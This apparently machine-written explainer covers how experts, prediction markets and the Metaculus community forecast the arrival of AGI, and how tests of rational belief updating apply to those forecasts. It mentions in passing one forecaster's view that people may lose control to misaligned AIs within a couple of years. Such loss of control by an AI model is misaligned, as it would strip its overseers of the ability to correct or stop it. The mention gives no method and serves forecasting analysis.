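# How forecasters and markets price the arrival of transformative AI when information is thin

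## What a timeline forecast is, and why the information is thin

A timeline forecast assigns probabilities to the dates by which artificial intelligence might reach a stated milestone. Two milestones get most of the attention. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though every forecaster defines it differently. Transformative AI is AI that changes living standards or human survival on a large and lasting scale. Nobody has seen either arrive, and the published dates differ by decades.

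In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). On 25 November he moved his timeline forward (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has a median of 2040 for full automation (podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) said 2050.

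Some of this gap exists because forecasters are predicting different events. According to The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. To pass his test, an agent must complete a broad suite of such tasks, and human teams with full access to the system must then spend months looking for a weak point without finding one. He expects full AGI, which he says includes feats like new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. The expert panel was forecasting something harder than minimal AGI, a commercial system that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel dated an easier software milestone to 2030.

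In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that a capability can exist inside a company well before customers use it, and customers can use it well before it shows up in productivity or jobs. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effect on the economy. A computer scientist who expects the capability by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

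Differences in wording don't explain all the variation in forecasts, though. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses one of the strictest definitions, which requires all the cognitive capabilities humans have, up to inventing something like general relativity, as well as physical skill. In January 2026 he thought such a system was five to ten years away, according to *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026). By October he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His forecast is now about the same as Legg's, even though Legg's definition is easier to meet.

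Forecasts are easier to compare when they date the same event. In an earlier debate, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, both forecast when US economic growth would pass 5%. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's forecast as 2055–2060 and Barnett's as 2035–2040. In the transcript published by Epoch AI, they agree that Erdil expects a wait roughly three times as long as Barnett does, and Barnett guesses that he differs by about the same factor from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

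Erdil's disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting team AI Futures Project, is of the same kind, and no choice of definition would resolve it. Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel got both to explain their odds, and Erdil traces the gap to one mechanism, the "software-only singularity". In this loop, computing power and the supply of real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AIs use the computing power more efficiently for AI research, which produces still better AIs. If the loop continues through many orders of magnitude instead of stopping early, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to put high odds on this. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and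 that a large acceleration would probably follow.

### Reading a timeline

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over arrival dates, and the single year in a headline only summarises it. In 2011, for example, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. His median was therefore 2028, the date by which he thought it was as likely as not to have arrived. The distribution is skewed towards later dates, with ten years between the 10% point and the median and twenty-two between the median and the 90% point. Someone who heard only "2028" would not know that Legg left a 10% chance for dates after 2050.

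Medians can also make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Erdil's median is 2040, but he also gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. He and Kokotajlo agreed that 20% and 50% were not very different in practice, since either is high enough to need a plan.

Calibration and the Brier score are common measures of forecasting accuracy. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

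Suppose Erdil gives the explosion before 2029 a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 60%, a figure assumed here for the sake of the arithmetic. Each forecast can be scored by its squared error, where lower is better. If the explosion happens, Erdil scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Kokotajlo (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, Erdil scores 0.04 and Kokotajlo 0.36. One of them will look much better in 2029, but a single result can't distinguish a bad forecaster from an unlucky one, because events with a true chance of 20% still happen one time in five. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, and the arrival of AGI provides only one.

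### Asking, betting and reading prices

The most direct way to get a forecast is to ask people for one. Researchers survey AI researchers, economists or the public. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability, and the platform pools the answers and scores them once the question resolves. Some studies also recruit superforecasters, people picked for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) drew its superforecasters from a pool to which Good Judgment Inc. adds top performers. The study's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which is a serious effort, but each survey contained a whole batch of questions.

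A respondent who is right about AGI may gain some reputation, but only a long time from now. Public figures may have other reasons for naming a date. Tom's Guide reported that Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may still believe the date he gives, but accuracy isn't his only concern when he gives it.

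Prediction markets pay traders directly for accuracy. A contract might pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a trader who thinks the event is 60% likely has a reason to buy at 40 cents. Anyone with an account can take part, including people with inside knowledge. But most of the trading is on subjects other than AI. In June 2026, a former technology chief of Metaculus reviewed the two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, for Asterisk (2026). Sport made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. On Polymarket, sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80%. AI had a few dozen markets, with $25 million in volume on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date.

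These traders do learn quickly whether they were right. Even among the questions that Asterisk judged potentially useful, most of the money was bet on ones that resolve within 90 days. It is less clear whether more trading makes prices more accurate, since higher volume went with better accuracy in markets that ran for 90 days or more but had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy in shorter ones. Contracts on events many years away also tie up the buyer's money until they resolve, which is one of several reasons not to read their prices directly as probabilities.

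Forecasters can also look at prices that traders set without trying to forecast AI, such as bond prices. A bond is a promise of fixed future payments, and its yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and collecting those payments. A bond that pays $104 in one year yields 4% at a price of $100 and about 5.05% at $99, so yields rise when prices fall. Traders measure these changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so the yield in this example rises by about 105 basis points. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation. If expected inflation is 2%, a 4% yield is a real rate of about 2%.

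Beliefs about AI can affect interest rates by changing how much people save. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years, or dead, have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. If enough investors believed transformative AI would arrive early, long-term real rates ought to be higher. Share prices also reflect beliefs about AI, since they depend on the profits investors expect from the companies that build AI, supply it or lose business to it.

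The participants here are pension funds, banks, insurers and ordinary savers, with far more money at stake than any prediction market attracts. They can see every day whether a position has gained or lost, but they can't tell from this whether the belief about AI behind it was right, because the same price also responds to inflation, government borrowing and much else. Sarma and colleagues also treat corporate spending as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to put more than $300 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. This spending is hard to interpret because the biggest spenders often also name the earliest dates, and a firm may spend out of fear that a rival will build transformative AI first, whatever it thinks of the odds.

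### Why there is so little to go on

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the outcome every day. AGI would arrive only once, so there are no earlier arrivals from which to take a base rate, and a forecast depends heavily on what is used instead. Sarma and colleagues cite both electrification, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, and ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of launch. A forecaster who starts from electrification will reach a very different estimate from one who starts from ChatGPT.

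Much of the best evidence is also private. How far AI already speeds up AI research may be the most informative single indicator, but a few laboratories hold the data that would show it, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. Outside forecasters get private data only when a laboratory chooses to release it. In November 2026, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so these figures measure progress almost directly.

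Insiders' impressions are an imperfect substitute for data. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with the AI tools of the day but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Public tests also give forecasters little new information once every leading model scores near the top. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, the best-known model scored about 43% in 2020, and its successor scored 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts.

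People interpret the same measurements differently, which limits how much additional measurement helps. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found enough disagreement about the implications of results like its own that it surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to find out where their views differed.

Without an agreed definition of AGI, people can disagree about whether it has already arrived. In September 2026 Legg called it premature to declare that it had, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently made that claim, according to CNA. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly considers the term underdefined and would rather move on to superintelligence. Forecasting platforms address this problem with resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. These rules make a question answerable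 but also narrow it, so a forecast can be scored as correct even if it was wrong about what people cared about.

Forecasters get feedback late, if at all. Legg's 2011 forecast has taken fifteen years to get near its median, and in September he was still "comfortable" with even odds by 2028. His November revision came during what VentureBeat described as ten days of AI-assisted breakthroughs, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Erdil's dates have moved as well. In April 2025, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* described his timelines as "2045+". Revisions like these are a poor substitute for outcomes in grading forecasters, because someone who revises toward the crowd may be responding to evidence or merely following other forecasters.

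Skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over to long-run questions either. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured argument. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy on ordinary questions and the experts knew the field, but nobody has the data to say whether that record or that knowledge should count for more.

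Finally, traders who correctly forecast transformative AI may get little or no benefit from their winnings. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years. Someone who holds that view gains little from a contract that pays a dollar in 2030. Someone who expects enormous abundance also gains little, since an extra dollar means less to a person who is already rich. Traders who expect slow progress have a stronger motive to bet because they expect to spend their winnings in a fairly normal world. This can push prices toward later dates even when everyone trades on honest beliefs.

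## How to tell whether a forecast has moved too far

Anyone can examine how an AGI forecast changes over time, even before the outcome is known. A rational forecaster should expect her next change to be zero on average. If she says 20% today but expects to say 30% next month, she should say 30% now.

A forecaster can expect her forecast to change without expecting it to rise or fall on average. Suppose her forecast is 20% and an AI company is about to publish a test result. There is a one-in-three chance that the result is good and raises her forecast to 40%, and a two-in-three chance that it is poor and lowers it to 10%. A fall is twice as likely as a rise but half as large, so her possible new forecasts average (1/3 × 40%) + (2/3 × 10%) = 20%, her current forecast.

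### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019; journal version 2021) builds a test for yes/no events on this property. The tester doesn't need to know what news the forecaster received or what she should have concluded from it.

The test compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps revising her forecast should, on average, be growing more certain.

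To prove this, let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's. Movement is (q − p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster knows p today, so 2p − 1 is fixed, and the expected value of p − q is zero because her expected next change is zero. The two quantities are therefore equal in expectation over one step, and adding up the steps extends the result to any period. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so the expected total movement over the question's life equals the uncertainty at the start. For a forecast that starts at 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

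Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by some fixed date goes 20%, 40%, 25%, 45%, 30%. Her movement is 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.125, more than three quarters of the total she should have expected by the time the question resolved. Yet her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.21.

This proves little, because the equality holds only on average over all the ways the news might have turned out, and she may just have received good news twice and bad news twice. Augenblick and Rabin worked out how much a single forecast must move before its movement counts as evidence on its own. For a forecast that starts at 50%, their simplest argument gives a cut-off of 5, which total movement can exceed at most 5% of the time. A tighter argument lowers the cut-off to 2.69, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.31. For a forecast that starts at 20%, the tighter formula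 gives about 2.2, which she would need about 55 swings of twenty points each to reach.

A large sample can show much more, because each step's movement minus its fall in uncertainty has an expected value of zero. The average over many independent questions should therefore be close to zero, and an ordinary significance test can be used to check whether it is close enough. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 24 paths like the one above.

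The test showed excess movement in 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved too much also tended to keep doing so. Among people who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless reporting could explain some of the excess movement, but to explain all of it, forecasters near 50% would have to misreport their beliefs with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

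Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, did better. Across some 286,000 sporting events, movement was 4.6% too high, and the excess fell to 1.2% once the researchers dropped the smallest trades. Three differences could explain this, and the comparison can't separate them. Bettors had money at stake, whereas the volunteers earned a fee for taking part and nothing for accuracy. Market prices also pool many people's views, and the bets were on sport rather than geopolitics.

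Excess movement also doesn't show which mistake a forecaster is making. She may be reading too much into new evidence or forgetting old evidence. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters who gave their earlier beliefs 95% of the proper weight, and made no other mistake, moved 14% too much. A forecaster who forgets everything except the latest signal will fail the movement test badly, but she can still be perfectly calibrated, because each forecast is right given that one signal.

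The main difficulty with AGI is that there are too few events to test forecasts on. Even a crowd forecast that has run for years gives only one path. Adding forecasters helps little, because they are all forecasting the same event and reading the same news.

### Weak signals and strong ones

Forecasters can read the direction of AI news correctly and still update by the wrong amount. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. To update, a forecaster converts her probability into odds and multiplies by this ratio. A forecast of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A signal with a ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 0.3, which is a probability of 23%. If she treats the same signal as having a ratio of 2, the odds rise to 0.5 and the probability to 33%. Few people could say whether 1.2 or 2 better fits an executive's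 hint of a breakthrough, but the resulting forecasts are ten percentage points apart.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people often know which way to revise a forecast but only roughly how far. Because they partly recognise this, they shade their estimate of the evidence's strength towards a moderate value, so they revise too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

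Their first experiment had 500 participants. One deck of cards held more diamonds and another held more spades. A computer picked one of the two with equal chance and showed the participant the suit of one card from it. Participants then stated the probability that the card came from each deck. By changing the mix of suits, the researchers varied the likelihood ratio from about 1.02 to about 20. Earlier experiments with a single signal of this kind had never used a ratio below 1.5, which may be why they mostly found that people moved too little.

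Participants inferred too much from a signal when its likelihood ratio was below about 1.8 and too little when it was above. Measured by the logarithm of that ratio, the weakest signals had more than twice their proper effect and the strongest had about two thirds of it. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, people treat a ratio of 1.2 as roughly 1.27. That would take the forecaster from 20% to 24%, a much smaller error than the jump to 33% in the example. A ratio of 20 should take her to 83%, but she would stop at about 66%. A single weak signal therefore causes only a small error, but the errors add up if she receives one every day.

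A second experiment with 500 people varied the starting probability and found the same pattern. A third used a more familiar setting, asking 500 basketball fans how a made or missed shot changed a team's chance of winning. A basket changes that chance little in the first quarter but can change it a lot near the end. Judged against a calculator based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it. In the card experiments the bias shrank as participants gained practice, so experienced forecasters may be less prone to it.

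Nobody knows the correct probability in real markets, so the researchers went back to measuring movement and uncertainty. They used the time left before a bet resolves as a stand-in for signal strength, since today's news usually matters more to tomorrow's outcome than to one months away. They studied more than 5 million Betfair transactions across about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in games and too little near the end.

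They found the same pattern in options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option's payoff depends on the index's level on a fixed date, so the prices of many options together imply a probability for each range of outcomes. The data covered 955 expiry dates from 1996 to 2018. Months before expiry, the implied probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. Uncertainty fell by more than prices moved only in roughly the last ten trading days. Option prices also reflect how much investors fear losses, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

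A forerunner of this idea appears in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992). *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) summarises it as the idea that people pay too much attention to how extreme evidence is and too little to how statistically reliable it is. "Strength" in this older work means extremity, not how much updating the evidence justifies. A spectacular demonstration of one AI system on one task would be extreme but unreliable evidence. A small improvement across thousands of tasks would be reliable but not extreme, and it would probably get less attention than it deserves.

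A question about AGI in 2035 is a long way from resolution, and most days bring only weak evidence about it. The market results therefore suggest that forecasters will move too much on ordinary news. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. But the theory of Augenblick and colleagues assumes that people notice the news and can tell which way it points. With AI they often can't. If a new model sets records but costs ten times as much to run, it isn't obvious whether AGI has come closer. People who are unsure of the direction tend to move their forecasts less, and so they underreact. Overreaction to weak news is therefore only a reasonable starting assumption about AI forecasts.

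### Revisions and errors

Once outcomes are known, economists can use another test, associated with Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko. It compares a forecaster's revision (the new forecast minus the old one) with her later error (the outcome minus the new forecast). She knew her revision when she issued the new forecast, so if she used her information well, the revision shouldn't help predict the error.

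Suppose forecasters raise their estimates of economic growth from 2% to 3%. They moved too little if growth after such revisions averages 3.5%, and too much if it averages 2.5%. A regression of forecast errors (actual growth minus the revised forecast) on revisions would have a slope of +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. A positive slope indicates underreaction and a negative slope indicates overreaction.

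Coibion and Gorodnichenko found positive slopes, a sign of underreaction, when they used the average forecast of a professional panel. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues later found mostly negative slopes for individual forecasters. These findings are compatible because the average forecast can underreact even when every forecaster overreacts.

Suppose some quantity has risen by 10 units, and each forecaster receives her own noisy reading of the rise. The readings are so noisy that each forecaster should move only a quarter of the way towards hers, but everyone overreacts and moves 40% of the way. The noise cancels across the group, so the readings average 10 and the average forecast rises by 4. Anyone who could see all the readings would know that the rise was close to 10. The average forecast is 6 too low, and later revisions will on average be upward. If the noise has three times the variance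 of the quantity itself, the regression slope is about −0.4 for individuals and +1.5 for their average.

Averaging forecasts removes noise only to the extent that people have different information. If a thousand forecasters all react to the same chart of AI progress, averaging removes none of the chart's noise, and the whole crowd can overreact. The average can also underreact when people update slowly. On a platform where many people haven't revisited their forecasts for months, it will lag behind the news even if everyone who does update gets it exactly right.

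Other research gives mixed guidance for AI. Bastianello and Imas (2025) review the evidence in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* and report that surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly show overreaction, more so at long horizons and for quantities whose changes soon fade. Underreaction is more common at short horizons and for quantities whose changes last. An AGI forecast has a very long horizon, which makes overreaction more likely, but gains in AI capability rarely reverse, which makes underreaction more likely.

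Whether people underreact or overreact to new information may also depend on the question they are answering. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when inferring the underlying state of affairs and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. By analogy, someone could underreact to a benchmark result when judging whether AI research is speeding up, and overreact to the same result when predicting the next score.

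The revision test can't be applied to AGI itself, because there is no outcome to compare forecasts with. It can be applied to shorter-run questions about benchmark scores or company revenue, though a forecaster's habits on those may not carry over to AGI.

### Why dates are harder to judge than probabilities

Many AI forecasts give a median arrival date, which can keep moving later without anyone making a mistake. Suppose AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.9 to the power t, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years, so the median is 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI, the yearly chance is still 10%, and the median is again 6.6 years away. Someone who checks every January will see the date slip by a year each time, and may conclude that the forecaster keeps getting it wrong.

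The rule that expected changes are zero applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians. For example, a forecast might start with a 65% chance that AGI arrives within a fixed ten-year window. There is a 90% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the first year, in which case the forecast slips to 61%, and a 10% chance that it does, in which case the forecast jumps to 100%. On average, the small fall and the large jump cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point with a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances, so a perfectly rational observer can revise in the same direction every day until the vote.

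Forecasters who are unsure of the yearly chance of AGI should push their median date back even faster as years pass without it. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that the yearly chance is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. Her median is a little over 8 years away. After five years without AGI, the 20% hypothesis looks much less likely, and her median is now more than 19 years away. She has correctly moved her median date back by 16 years over those five years.

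If a forecaster keeps the same median date as years pass without arrival, the forecast has therefore moved earlier. Legg's 2011 forecast had a median of 2028. Drawing straight lines between the three points he gave puts about 42% on arrival by 2026. Nothing had arrived by then, and removing that 42% leaves a median of around 2040. By standing by 2028 in September 2026, he had in effect brought his forecast forward by more than a decade, although some of the difference may come from his present milestone, minimal AGI, being easier to reach.

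Large swings in a date are also hard to judge. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how much it should move, but a date has no such bounds. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, can be almost certain to occur under some process. A version of the test works only if the tester also knows how uncertain the forecaster was, in which case the variance of the forecaster's distribution replaces p(1 − p). A ten-year drop in a median, such as the one on the best-known Metaculus question about AGI, might therefore be an overreaction from someone who was sure of the date to within five years, but ordinary for someone whose distribution covered a century.

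If forecasters keep bringing their dates forward, that alone does not show that they are underreacting and should move further each time. Underreaction would produce a long run of revisions in one direction, but so can good forecasting. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and a forecaster gives fast progress a 20% chance. Each year brings a sign that is twice as likely to be encouraging if progress is fast. Four encouraging signs in a row should take her from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. Before the first sign, the chance of such a run was about 5%, which is low but not implausible. The direction of her revisions also does not show whether they were the right size, because she would still have revised upwards four times if she had moved half as far or twice as far each time.

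Faster progress than expected would raise measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and research speed together, so the recent underestimates of them are not independent errors. This weakens the usual reply that AI forecasters have been too low on many different questions. If the errors on a hundred forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information about the average error as two independent forecasts would.

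## Crowd forecasts of AGI: the Metaculus question and traded contracts

The best-known crowd forecast of AGI is the median answer to the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). About 1,900 people have entered a forecast since the question opened in August 2020, and it can stay open until the end of 2199. Economists also use the median as data. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, for example, Björkegren (2026) sorts AI model releases by whether the median date moved earlier or later around them.

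### What has to happen

Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, has a market that copies the question's original rules in full, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. One AI system has to do all of the following:

- pass as human for two hours in a conversation with text, images and audio, while judges try hard to expose it (an adversarial Turing test)
- control robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
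- average at least 90% on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt

Separate programs joined together don't count. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress while it builds the car.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, its developers credibly state that it could meet the criteria, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority that it has arrived, whichever comes first. The resolution date is when the public hears of the system, which may be well after a laboratory has built it.

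The rules have also changed. A March 2026 copy of the question, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, has only the 90% average, without the earlier 75% minimum in every subject. Metaculus lets its administrators clarify open questions if they judge this fair to people who have already forecast. Because of this small change to the rules, the medians from 2020 and 2026 don't refer to exactly the same event.

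None of the four tests measures an effect on the economy. A commenter on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) called them technical benchmarks that people merely presume will coincide with the transformative effects they care about. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the Metaculus question resolving because of a system that the market's creator doesn't consider AGI. That market holds less than 200 units of play money and reflects a handful of opinions. The few Metaculus users who answer the follow-up questions do expect large effects. According to Metaculus, the median forecast from 35 of them is 7.4% annual world economic growth five years after AGI.

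### How the site produces one date

Each user enters a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus combines these distributions, giving recent ones more weight, and reports the median of the result. The nth-oldest forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, the latest 100 forecasts carry about 70% of the total weight and the latest 200 about 90%.

The community forecast can also move when nobody has changed their prediction. In an example from the site's help pages, Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins with a forecast of 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

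### Six years of revisions

In the second half of 2020, the median was about 2032. It had climbed to 2047 by October 2021, then fell to 2036 in April 2022. In late March 2023, Leong reported it as about ten years away, or roughly 2033.

The median's climb of fifteen years in fourteen months is hard to explain. A median moves later as time passes without AGI arriving, but that effect could produce so large a shift only if forecasters had given AGI a high probability of arriving during those months. One commenter on Leong's post recalled that research in 2021 had, if anything, supported faster progress.

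The median's six-year fall has a better explanation. It coincided with three releases within about ten days around the start of April 2022: Google's language model PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, a study of how to train large models more efficiently. But some of the movement that month was too fast to be a response to research. On 19 April the blog New Savanna (2022) recorded a Metaculus date for AI of November 2032 at about 2 p.m. and June 2032 at 4:42 p.m. By early the next morning the date was February 2032.

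The number of forecasters also rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the weighting formula would have given the 70 newcomers almost 90% of the weight. The fall could therefore mean that existing forecasters read the new papers and changed their minds, or that the excitement attracted people who already expected AGI early, and the median alone can't show which. The link to the April papers is also uncertain, since one of Leong's commenters placed the turning point in December 2021 and another thought the data were too noisy to pick a month.

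Other readers of the post tried to extrapolate the trend. A straight line fitted to the whole series fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and implied that AGI would arrive on 9 October 2025, when the forecast date would equal the current date. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and gave 31 October 2023. Both days passed without AGI. Such extrapolation was bound to be unreliable, because when a crowd uses its information well, its past revisions don't predict its next one.

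Since then the date has mostly stayed in the early 2030s:

| When | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
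| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

The early median date at the start of 2025 came soon after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored much higher than earlier models in mathematics and programming. By October, less than a year later, the median had moved more than three years later, more than reversing any shift toward earlier dates that o3 had prompted. It moved earlier again in 2026, during the same months in which Hassabis shortened his estimate.

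The changes in the table are small compared with the crowd's uncertainty, even though they look like repeated overreaction. If the early-2025 distribution were bell-shaped, its quartiles would imply a standard deviation of about 8.5 years, or a variance of about 73. The quartiles in the last row imply a variance of about 40. When forecasters use information well, the squared changes in their forecast should on average add up to the fall in variance, which here is 33. The four squared changes in the table add up to about 10. This check is rough, because the real distribution has a long tail of late dates and the rule applies to its mean, not its median, but it shows no sign of excess movement from one season to the next. There is better evidence of overreaction over hours and days in April 2022.

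### The robot and the companion question

The question requires all four tests to be passed, so the date depends largely on the hardest one. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by the end of 2030 there is a 90% chance of passing the knowledge test, 90% for programming, 75% for the Turing test and 60% for the robot. If these were independent, the chance of passing all four would be 36%, even though each is more likely than not. Progress on the tests is correlated, which raises the figure, but it cannot exceed the 60% for the robot.

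Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which doesn't involve a robot. The system must pass a less demanding Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam) and learn to explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027, a little over three years before the median for general AI. That gap was down from about eight years in March 2023. The robot requirement can't account for the whole gap, because the general question also has a harder Turing test.

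A third Metaculus question suggests how much the robot matters. Its forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be January 2030, ten months before the first general AI. Medians can't strictly be added like this, and only 357 people answered that question. Still, the order is easier to understand if forecasters expect AI to outthink everyone before anybody demonstrates a robot that can build the car. It would make no sense if "general AI" simply meant AI that matches people. One of Leong's commenters noticed the same oddity in 2023, and another attributed it to the different criteria.

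According to Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), the forecast date for the weakly general question was January 2026 in July 2023, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. Around the end of 2024 it was December 2026, and it later moved to June 2028 before coming back to September 2027. Over three years of rapid progress, the expected date of a fairly modest system moved twenty months later.

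Part of the reason may be the question's resolution criteria. The SAT clause allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Companies train their models on much of the public internet and rarely publish the contents, so a model could get a perfect score without anyone being able to show that it qualifies. A capable commercial chatbot could also fail the adversarial Turing test, because a judge can expose it by asking for something its maker has trained it to refuse. And no AI company has much to gain from training a model to hide what it is, or from paying for a robot to build a toy Ferrari. Some of the remaining forecast wait therefore reflects doubt about whether anyone will try to meet the criteria.

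### Contracts on an announcement

The AGI contracts on the two largest prediction markets avoid such checklists. They pay out when a company says that it has AGI.

Polymarket's contract for 2025 paid out if OpenAI or an official representative announced by 31 December that it "has created an artificial general intelligence", according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. A Yes share, which pays $1 if the event happens, sold for about 27 cents early that year. About 1,000 traders bought and sold $358,000 worth of shares, and the last Yes shares sold for a tenth of a cent.

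The same bet for 2026 started lower, at 11% to 15% on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi in late 2025, according to The Information. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* reported a Polymarket price of 12% in early June 2026, with only $78,000 traded in total. By comparison, The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model.

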